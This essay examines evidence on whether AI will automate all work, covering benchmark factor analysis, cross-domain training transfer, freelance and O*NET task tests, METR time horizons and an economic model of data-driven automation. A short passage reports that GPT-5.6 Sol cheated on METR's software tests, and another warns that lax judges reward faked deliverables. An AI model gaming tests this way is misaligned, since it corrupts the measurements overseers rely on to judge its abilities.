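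Researchers have borrowed Spearman's method, called factor analysis, for AI. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the translation: models take the place of the people sitting the test, tasks take the place of the questions, and the analysis separates variation that the tasks share from variation peculiar to one task. Imagine a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. If one overall grade per model is enough to predict most of the scores in its row, the tests have a strong common factor. Its strength is the share of all the variation in scores that the overall grade accounts for. In the simplest case, where each of *K* tests has the same correlation *r* (zero or more) with every other test, the share is

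share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The share is 20% for five unrelated tests (r = 0), because the grade can do no better than track one of them, and 100% for five perfectly correlated tests (r = 1).

AI models are close to the top of this range. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the eight tests with enough data, all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. For the 19 models with scores on all of five tests (general knowledge, simple arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science), a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten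 benchmarks. Earlier studies found weaker correlations, averaging 0.56 and 0.73 in two reviewed by *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

Some of the common factor comes from the passage of time. Phones and cars both improved between 2005 and 2025, so their quality is correlated across years even though neither made the other better. Krakauer allowed for this by subtracting a straight-line trend from each test, leaving only how far each model scored above or below the trend for its date. The average correlation on the five tests was then 0.71 and the common factor's share was 77%, matching the formula. So models that are good for their date on one test still tend to be good for their date on the others.

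The common factor may also be getting weaker. On four of the tests, its share was 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. The last group includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and gained most on difficult mathematics and science. But that group has only four models, too few to establish a trend.

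Krakauer also looked for specialised abilities besides the general one. After the common factor was subtracted, seven of the ten pairs of tests had negative correlations, and the average was −0.24. That average is mostly a result of the subtraction, because a model's scores above and below its overall grade must roughly cancel out. With five equally weighted tests, this forces an average of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and simple arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests at least two partly separate skills.

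A common factor, however strong, doesn't show that skill carries over. The collection of 500 separate programs could produce one too. Suppose its maker sells three editions, on which engineers spent a week, a month and a year per program. The third edition would probably do best on almost every task, and one overall grade would predict nearly all the scores, yet no skill would have passed between programs. Real AI companies also work on many benchmarks at once, and they train on overlapping text from the internet. Krakauer likewise distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a cause.

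The analysis also covers only tasks that somebody has tested. People often choose benchmark tasks because they are easy to score, so most are short and written, with a known answer. A high correlation between a mathematics exam and a science exam is weak evidence of how well a model would calm a frightened patient. Even among written exams, the result can depend on which tests are included. In Krakauer's data, short programming problems had a correlation of only 0.04 with a harder test of general knowledge. The ten benchmarks behind the 75% figure may overlap heavily, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the result partly as a fault in current testing, since many benchmarks measure the same thing.

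When every model scores zero on a task, the scores don't vary, so they can't be correlated with scores on other tasks, and the task drops out of the analysis. Yet these tasks matter most to whether AI will eventually do everything.

### Training on one kind of task and testing on another

Experiments can provide better evidence, because researchers can train a model on one kind of task and measure how its performance on another changes. Many of these experiments start with mathematics and code, where a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one or run its code. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. Much paid work, such as giving legal advice, cannot be checked this way. If skill learned on checkable tasks does not carry over to other tasks, rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

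An early study, *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), had discouraging results. It compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before this kind of training, using 16 benchmarks. On average, scores rose by 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task the models had practised and fell by 3.19 points on other kinds. Models that had practised mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on questions about subjects such as law, finance and medicine. These questions still have set answers, so they only partly resemble work that nobody can check automatically.

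Individual models differed widely from these averages. One coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on everything else. A 14-billion-parameter version of the same model gained about 25 points on code and 24 on everything else. Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one copy of a small model on mathematics, a second on code and a third on other subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. None made a statistically significant gain on the other two areas combined. Oddly, the third copy got better at mathematics and worse at the subjects it was trained on.

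Some of the losses may have little to do with skill. The starting version of one finance model scored 3.26% on medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. Random guessing should get about a third right, so the model was probably losing marks for the form of its answers. We can therefore learn almost nothing about its medical knowledge from the further fall to 1.28%.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that the training method makes a large difference to whether skill at mathematics carries over to other tasks. They trained two copies of a model with 14 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with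 imitation and to 53.8% with reinforcement learning. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage, the average score fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with imitation but rose to 53.2% with reinforcement learning.

This is close to a real case of the two companies' systems, since the copies were similarly good at mathematics but had very different results elsewhere. Imitation also changed the model's internal workings and choice of words more than reinforcement learning did, which fits the idea that imitation overwrote older skills. But the gain from reinforcement learning was uneven. More than half of it came from the test of questions about a passage, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, while the score for instruction-following rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

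Huan and colleagues may have found more carry-over than Hu and colleagues because they started with a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained further as an assistant. Almost any practice at answering questions might help such a model. Hu and colleagues used models that could already follow basic instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found nearly the reverse for training on code. That training helped a model that could already follow instructions on most other tests, but it made a base model's answers so rigid in format that the model lost marks on other tests. Training on mathematics helped with logic puzzles but often made coding worse, so skill doesn't reliably carry over even between two subjects where answers can be checked.

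Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared checkable and uncheckable tasks more directly in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model with the same method and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. For open-ended chat, the reward came from a reward model, a second AI model trained on human preferences to score replies. For mathematics, it came from either an automatic check of the answer or the reward model. They tested all the copies on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and two sets of open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard), where another AI model judged how often their replies beat a rival's.

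| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with an automatic check improved open-ended replies, producing about 45% of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval 2 and about 71% on Arena-Hard. Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. Another model, trained on 46 times as many of them from many subjects, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the main comparisons on a model twice the size.

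In the other direction, from chat to mathematics, carry-over was almost complete. Chat training raised the mathematics score nearly as much as practising mathematics did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about which answers are correct. The speed of the gain suggests another explanation. Training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the mathematics score from 71.6% to 76.4%, and using five times as many added less than three points more. Training that works this quickly probably draws out skill that the base model had already learned from its training text, and it may do much less for tasks that people seldom write about.

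The models' scores on open-ended requests also depended on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced the first judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 61.2% to 21.9% and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9% to 8.9%. The chat-trained model still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13. Both tests also consist of single replies, which are very different from the complete freelance projects in tests such as the Remote Labor Index.

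These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, whose results may differ in size. Still, the experiments suggest that skill from checkable tasks carries over in part, and that engineers can make up much of the difference by training on open-ended tasks directly. A task without an automatic check can still have a reward, as long as people can recognise a good result and enough of them have recorded their opinions. People can easily judge a chat reply, which takes a minute to read. A chief executive's strategy might take ten years to prove right or wrong, and a reward model trained on people's first impressions would favour strategies that sound good.

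## What tests on real work show

Suppose an AI model passes 60 out of 100 tasks in a test. It might have a 60% chance of passing each task, or it might always pass the same 60 and never pass the other 40. The outlook for full automation is very different in these two cases. In the first case, if someone can recognise a good result, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99). In the second case, more attempts won't help because the model can never do the remaining 40 tasks.

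A model has even competence if it is about as likely to succeed at one task as at any other that people find equally hard. It has patchy competence if it nearly always succeeds at some of those tasks and nearly always fails at others. If competence is even, AI should get similar scores on different samples of work, and how long a task takes a skilled person should be a good guide to whether AI can do it. If competence is patchy, scores should depend heavily on which work the testers picked, and models that can do long jobs should fail at some much quicker ones.

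### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on 240 complete freelance projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans, logos and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents, which are models set up to use software and work through many steps, received the client's brief and input files. Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's.

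In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, about 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average. Most of the failures were clear defects rather than matters of taste. Across the agents, 35.7% of the deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had problems such as corrupt or empty files. Some videos ran for a few seconds when the client had asked for several minutes. The successes were mostly in a few kinds of work, such as sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

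By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of this rise may have come from better test conditions. The original agents could spend up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and the other two new models $50. The new models also worked with a second agent that inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page has no scores for later models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the best rate may well be higher by now.

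The automation rate is not an estimate of how much remote work AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client, which probably made the test easier for AI. They also left out work that evaluators couldn't easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end software, which probably made it harder, since programming is one of AI's strengths. A professional wouldn't necessarily score 100% either, because evaluators would sometimes prefer the original freelancer's work to a second freelancer's work on the same brief.

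The Center for AI Safety also found that AI's success rates were flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken people longer. The models still could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. The analysis had few successes to draw on (15 for GPT-5.5, 20 for Opus 4.8 and about 38 for Fable 5), so the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain, but a steep fall in success rates would probably have been visible.

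The time a freelance job takes a human seems to be a poor measure of how difficult it is for AI. An AI that can do one job may fail at another that takes a human less time, because the two can require different skills, just as a good high jumper may be hopeless at the javelin.

### When an AI judges the work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The center adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier models was close to the human evaluators' rate of roughly 3%. On two newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. Its pass rates were about 2.9 and 2.3 times the human ones, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right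 order.

For example, one client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and current agents are bad at using such software.

An unreliable judge is a problem for training as well as testing, because a reward model that accepted faked pictures would train AI to fake them.

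### Thousands of written tasks

AI does far better on short written tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI's answers on 6,648 tasks from O*NET. GPT-5 turned each task into scenarios of about 150 words that included all the information needed. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each scenario in no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

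Across all models, 60.0% of answers scored at least 7. About half (49.7%) were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27.0% were better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The title refers to two ways this progress might have happened. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding at them. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at almost everything. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. Newer models gained about as much on long tasks as on short ones, and gained similar amounts in most of the 22 groups of occupations, which is good evidence that progress on written work is broad.

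However, these percentages apply only to tasks that a language model had some chance of doing. Before the survey, Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen 18,786 tasks in O*NET, and dropped any for which a language model would save less than 10% of a worker's time. That left 11,768 tasks, or 62.6%. A second screen removed scenarios that called for anything other than written output. As a result, the 69.0% success rate for installation, maintenance and repair covers only the written work in those jobs, not the repairs. That was the highest rate of any occupational group, and the lowest was law, at 49.8%.

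We can roughly estimate how much the first screen matters by counting every task it removed as a failure. A 70% success rate on the remaining tasks then becomes about 44% of the whole list, and a perfect score becomes 62.6%. AI may be able to do some of the removed tasks by other means, such as controlling a robot, but the survey provides no evidence about that.

Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, success rates will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on how long the task takes. They describe this as an upper bound, because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may slow. For answers at least as good as an average worker's, the projection is 85% to 96%. The projection cannot show whether AI will ever do every task, because the S-shaped curve behind it approaches 100% without reaching it, whatever the data. A 95% success rate in 2030 could also mean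 either that AI fails one time in twenty at every task or that it always fails at one task in twenty. The study used at most two scenarios per task, too few to identify tasks that no model can do.

The conditions were also easier than in a real job, because each scenario included all the necessary information. Workers often have to get it from colleagues or find it in badly organised files. In an interview for Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warned against treating the success rates as the share of tasks that firms could or should automate today.

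### How long a task AI can do

The best-known measure of AI's progress on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. It is a measure of difficulty, and the model itself usually takes much less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Experts attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. (It estimates the time for tasks without reliable attempts.) The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

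P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T / H)ᵏ)

where *P(T)* is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time *T*, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *T* equals *H*, the chance is 1/2. The 80% horizon is the length at which (T / H)ᵏ equals 1/4. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for recent models.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
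|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

A model can have a long horizon at 50% reliability but a short one at the reliability many jobs need. Mythos Preview's horizons of 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80% imply that *k* is about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model's 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

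Horizons have grown fast. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes. Mythos Preview's, three years later, was roughly 300 times as long. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024.

METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. As models run out of tasks they can't do, the results depend more on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports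 that correcting one mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tests. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was scored, and didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

Even within software, GPT-5's reliability varies widely among tasks that take people a similar amount of time. METR examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In six attempts at each task, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶), rather than about two-thirds.

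METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A difference of three orders of magnitude would mean that a model with a 16-hour horizon in software has a horizon of about a minute in another field.

METR also explains why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs with eight-hour days. Besides the differences between fields, the human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who already knows the code and the company might need much less than eight hours for the same task. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In METR's tests, AI did worse on the messier tasks, and its performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole.

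### Two readings of a flat line

Success falls much faster as tasks get longer in METR's tests than in the MIT survey. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to both sets of data. Making a task ten times longer would cut a 60% success rate to about 53% on the survey's curve, but to about 34% on METR's. Errors in workers' estimates of task length could have flattened the survey's curve, but they calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap. They think it's more likely that the work itself differs. METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with definite answers, while the survey's come from almost every occupation.

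In both the MIT survey and the Remote Labor Index, which cover varied work, a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI will succeed. From the survey, Mertens and colleagues describe a tide that rises across all tasks, while from the index, the Center for AI Safety describes a jagged frontier, with easy and impossible tasks side by side. A success rate that barely changes with length is consistent with both descriptions, because all tasks could be about equally hard for AI, or their difficulty could vary enormously for reasons unrelated to length.

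The horizon is a misleading measure when the line is nearly flat, because a small rise in success anywhere on the line moves the horizon a long way. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates. In the survey, the task length that the best models could manage at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds even faster than METR's results. At an 80% success rate, that length never exceeded about five minutes.

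### Documents, spreadsheets and slides

GDPval, a test created by OpenAI, gives the strongest evidence that AI can match professionals. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes its 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on real work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the expert or better on just under half of these tasks.

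Scores have risen a great deal since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Later results come from a different version of the test, in which the research firm Artificial Analysis ranks models against each other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports 1,760 points for Fable 5, 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. The newer models are clearly better than GPT-5.5, but these points can't be converted into the share of tasks on which a model matches a human expert.

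GPT-5.5 matched or beat a professional on 84.9% of the tasks in GDPval but only 6.25% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. This large gap suggests that the model is better at some kinds of work than others, though the tests differ in more than subject. GDPval covers only occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are not physical, and each of its tasks comes with clear instructions and the necessary files. Most of the work it tests results in documents, slides and spreadsheets, which AI can produce and check far more easily than animations or 3D models. GDPval also tests only a single attempt, so the model never has to ask the client what they want or revise the work after criticism.

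Scores also depend on how a test treats partly completed work. When Hong and colleagues tested AI on the work of Epoch's own staff, the leading models earned an average of 65% of the points on a marking scheme. A model could score 65% on every task without finishing any of them. On the Remote Labor Index, work that a client would reject gets no credit.

### Famous theorems and quick jobs

The widest gap is between mathematics and some everyday professional work. In 2026, AI proved famous mathematical conjectures that experts had failed to prove for decades. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, after helping to solve long-unsolved ones. It also announces two further results on the gaps between prime numbers. Yet two months before GPT-6 Astra's release, the best agents tested on the Remote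 Labor Index still couldn't transcribe music to a professional standard, which many trained musicians can do after listening to a recording a few times.

These results come from different models, and GPT-6 Astra might do better at transcription. But individual models also have very uneven scores. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 52.7% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional assignments in 55 fields, and 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of using software tools. Each test's designers choose its difficulty, so a lower percentage doesn't by itself mean a weaker skill. Still, if the AutomationBench score reflects difficulty with routine software use, few people who could solve research-level mathematics problems would have the same difficulty.

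Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof line by line and show the model its mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues found that many freelance projects failed because the AI agents couldn't tell whether their work was right, especially when checking it meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game. A musician can find a wrong note in a transcription by playing it back and comparing it with the recording, but an agent that can't hear the difference can't correct it, however well it reasons.

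So a proof of a famous theorem is weaker evidence of the ability to do other jobs when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. A person who can prove such a theorem could probably learn most office jobs, but in AI the two abilities can develop years apart.

### How broad progress leaves large gaps

AI models can get better at every task while remaining much better at some than others. Suppose that AI has a 60% chance of success at writing a routine report and a 2.5% chance at making an animated advertisement. In odds, these are 3 to 2 and 1 to 39. Now suppose a new model multiplies the odds of success at every task by seven. The chance of success rises to 91% for the report and 15% for the advertisement, so the gap between them grows from about 58 percentage points to 76. The advertisement's rise from 2.5% to 15% is close to the actual rise in the best score on the Remote Labor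 Index between October 2025 and July 2026.

The strong common factor in benchmark scores is also consistent with this, because it can appear even if every model does badly on one of the tests.

Someone who expects full automation could argue that two more improvements of the same size would raise the chance of success on the advertisement to 56% and then to 90%, and that AI will do the hard tasks too, only later than the easy ones. A sceptic can reply that an average of 2.5% may consist of a few projects AI can do and many it has no chance of doing, and that multiplying odds of zero by seven still gives zero.

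The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this reply. The six agents in the original results had 25 successes in total, so they completed at most 25 different projects. Fable 5 completed roughly 38, at least 13 of which must have been projects that all six agents had failed. Those projects had looked impossible for AI nine months earlier. Fable 5 still failed about 200 projects, and the scores alone can't show how many of them later AI systems will complete.

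Most of what people know about AI's competence comes from tests on a small part of the economy. The AI training company Mercor matched 29 public benchmarks to the O*NET list, and its *A benchmark map of the US economy* reports that the benchmarks covered only 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%. They covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

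## How automating some tasks could lead to automating the rest

An AI system that can't do a task may help to produce another system that can, just as a lathe can't weave cloth but can be used to make looms. The work AI does now might supply data for training AI on other tasks, or research that improves AI. So premise 3 could be true even if AI's present skills carry over poorly to the remaining tasks.

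### Data as a by-product of work

Every reviewed contract is also an example of how to review a contract, and software can learn from it. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, work out what would happen in an economy where all work left data behind like this. They start from the task model, but let K(i), a machine's hourly output of task *i*, depend on data:

K(i) = f(i) × D(i)^η

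Here *D(i)* is the stock of data about task *i*, and *f(i)* is how well suited the task is to learning from data. The exponent *η* (eta), between 0 and 1, measures the returns to data, so 1% more data raises a machine's output by about η%. If η is 0.2, ten times as much data makes machines only about 58% more productive.

Each unit of output from task i adds to D(i), the stock of data on that task, whether a person or a machine produced it, and the data never goes out of date. People who do a task therefore help produce the data used to train the machines that replace them.

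The model also needs a rule for combining the outputs of tasks into total output, *Y*. If *y(i)* is the output of task *i*, the rule is

Y = [ Σ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

where *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. If the price of one task's output falls by 1% relative to another's, customers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1, like wiring and roofing a house, and substitutes when it is above 1, like driving a taxi and driving a bus.

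### Why gaps between tasks close or widen

Whether machines end up doing every task depends largely on whether the tasks with little data catch up. For example, machines might do both contract review and contract negotiation, with 1% more data about review but no other difference between the tasks. The extra data makes machines η% more productive at review, which makes review η% cheaper. If customers buy σ% more review for each 1% it is cheaper, they buy σ × η% more review than negotiation, and review produces σ × η% more new data. If σ × η is less than 1, review's lead in new data is smaller than its existing 1% lead, so the overall lead shrinks. If σ × η is more than 1, the lead grows.

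The threshold is therefore σ = 1/η. According to the paper's first proposition, the share of tasks done by machines approaches 100% at or below this threshold. The proof, by contradiction, assumes that people keep some tasks forever. They would then keep producing data about those tasks, and machines would become more productive at them without limit. People could keep the tasks only if machine time also became more expensive without limit, relative to wages. Below the threshold this can't happen, because no task gets far enough ahead of the others to bid up the price of machine time that much.

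When tasks are complements, η is less than 1 and 1/η is more than 1, so in this model the economy always ends in full automation. Complementarity pushes production towards the tasks that lag behind, and these then accumulate the data they lacked. It is also usually an argument against expecting rapid change, because the slowest task holds back total output.

Under the second proposition, people keep some tasks for good above the threshold if tasks also differ enough in how well they use data. Firms use machines for tasks with a lot of data, which produces more data and leads firms to use more machines there. Machine time becomes so valuable in those tasks that firms leave the others to people, even though machines keep getting better at the others too. Some tasks can also go back from machines to people.

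Farboodi and colleagues illustrate the model with η = 0.2, which puts the threshold at σ = 5. This seems very high for the economy as a whole. If nursing became 1% cheaper relative to contract review, customers would have to buy 5% more nursing for every contract reviewed. But the threshold falls as η rises, to only 1.25 at η = 0.8. Surprisingly, this means permanent partial automation is more likely if machines get more out of extra data.

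Wages eventually stop growing if machines take over every task, but grow without limit if people keep some. So complementary tasks, which economists often expect to protect workers, are bad for wages in the long run here.

### A chain of three tasks

The model so far assumes that data from one task is useless for every other task. Another version adds data spillovers, in which data from one task makes machines better at another. How well machines do each task then depends on a weighted sum of the data from all tasks, with larger weights for more useful data.

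For example, take three legal tasks: reviewing contracts, negotiating them and mediating disputes over them. A negotiator can learn from reviewed contracts which terms are common, and a mediator can use records of negotiations to work out what each side wanted. If σ is 10 and η is 0.2, well above the threshold, and review starts with by far the most data, people might do the negotiating and mediating forever without spillovers.

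If each piece of data about review is a tenth as useful for negotiation as negotiation's own data, machines will always be at least 63% as productive at negotiation as at review (0.1^0.2 ≈ 0.63). Productivity at review rises faster than the price of machine time, so negotiation eventually becomes worth automating. Machines then produce a lot of negotiation data, which eventually makes mediation worth automating too.

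The fifth proposition in *Data-Driven Automation* generalises this result. If data can spill over from every task to every other, directly or through intermediate tasks, machines end up doing all tasks, whatever the values of σ and η. The spillovers can be weak, but they can't fade to nothing. This condition is much easier to meet than a requirement for general skill, since an AI system that is good at reviewing contracts doesn't also have to be good at mediation. The partial carry-over that researchers have found between mathematics and open-ended chat might be enough, if similar links join every pair of tasks.

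However, the condition requires a loop, not just a one-way chain. The chain from review to negotiation to mediation works only because review, the first task, has the most data. If mediation had the most data and none of it helped with the other two tasks, people might keep reviewing and negotiating indefinitely. Records of disputes do help with review, because they show which clauses cause trouble, and this turns the chain into a loop. It is less clear what would create a loop between writing software and calming frightened patients.

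Even a closed loop can take extremely long to have its effect. In the example, with round numbers for the amounts of labour and machinery, firms begin to automate negotiation when machines are about 100 times as productive as people at review. They begin to automate mediation when machines are about a million times as productive. Because η is 0.2, the second step requires about 10²⁰ times as much data about review as the first. (These figures are a rough calculation from the model's equations, and a lower σ makes them much smaller.)

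Spillovers can also delay automation elsewhere. Farboodi and colleagues divide the economy into a data-rich core, such as software, and a periphery with weak links to it. When tasks are substitutes, stronger spillovers within the core can delay the periphery's automation, because they make machine time more valuable in the core. When tasks are complements, stronger spillovers can speed it up, because a more productive core needs less machine time. Rapid progress in software could therefore delay the automation of nursing if tasks are substitutes, or bring it closer if they are complements.

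### How slow the last part is

The propositions about full automation describe a limit that the economy approaches without reaching. The paper also works out the speed, for an economy with no spillovers, a fixed stock of machines and σ below 1/η. In the long run, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law:

share left to people ∝ t^(−η/(1−η))

where *t* is time. Under exponential decline, the share would halve every so many years. Under a power law, each halving takes longer than the one before.

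| Returns to data (η) | Share left to people falls in proportion to | Time needed for the share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/t^0.25 | 16 times as long as so far |
| 0.5 | 1/t | twice as long as so far |
| 0.8 | 1/t^4 | 1.2 times as long as so far |

If people still did 10% of tasks in year 30, their share would fall to 5% by year 36 with η = 0.8, but not until year 480 with η = 0.2. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people would keep doing them because human labor would be cheaper.

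At first, machines take over tasks at a nearly steady pace. In the paper's simulation, the pace drops noticeably only when machines do about 95% of tasks, so an observer who extrapolated from the first 90% would predict full automation far too early. In simulations with spillovers, machines do a larger share of tasks at any given date, but the long-run slowdown remains.

The slowdown depends on the stock of machines being fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let savings pay for more machines, data makes machines more productive, the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines produce more data. In this version, output becomes infinite and every task is automated within a finite time. Infinite output is impossible, and they prove the result only for an economy in which all tasks are alike, which removes the hardest part of the problem. Still, companies are building data centres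 quickly, so the version with a fixed stock probably underestimates the speed of automation.

### What the model assumes about data

The model's formula for K(i) largely guarantees the model's conclusion, because it makes K(i) grow without limit as D(i) grows, for every task. This means that no task is impossible for machines, and that more data can always improve the quality of their work. Farboodi and colleagues note that when tasks are complements, full automation follows from *any* formula in which productivity grows without limit. The result is therefore robust to the exact shape of the curve, but it relies heavily on the assumption that productivity has no ceiling.

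In a modified version of the model, tasks are complements and machines improve without limit at everything except nursing, where they can never do more than half as much per hour as a person. If there are as many machine-hours as hours of human labour, people permanently keep two-thirds of the nursing tasks. Machines do the rest, because the economy has little else to use them for.

Farboodi and colleagues defend unlimited gains by pointing out that the cost of the machine's output is what matters, and that this cost also falls if machines become more plentiful. That is a good reply when the ceiling is low, but not when it is zero. With the low ceiling in the nursing example, ten times as many machines would reduce people's share from two-thirds to one-sixth.

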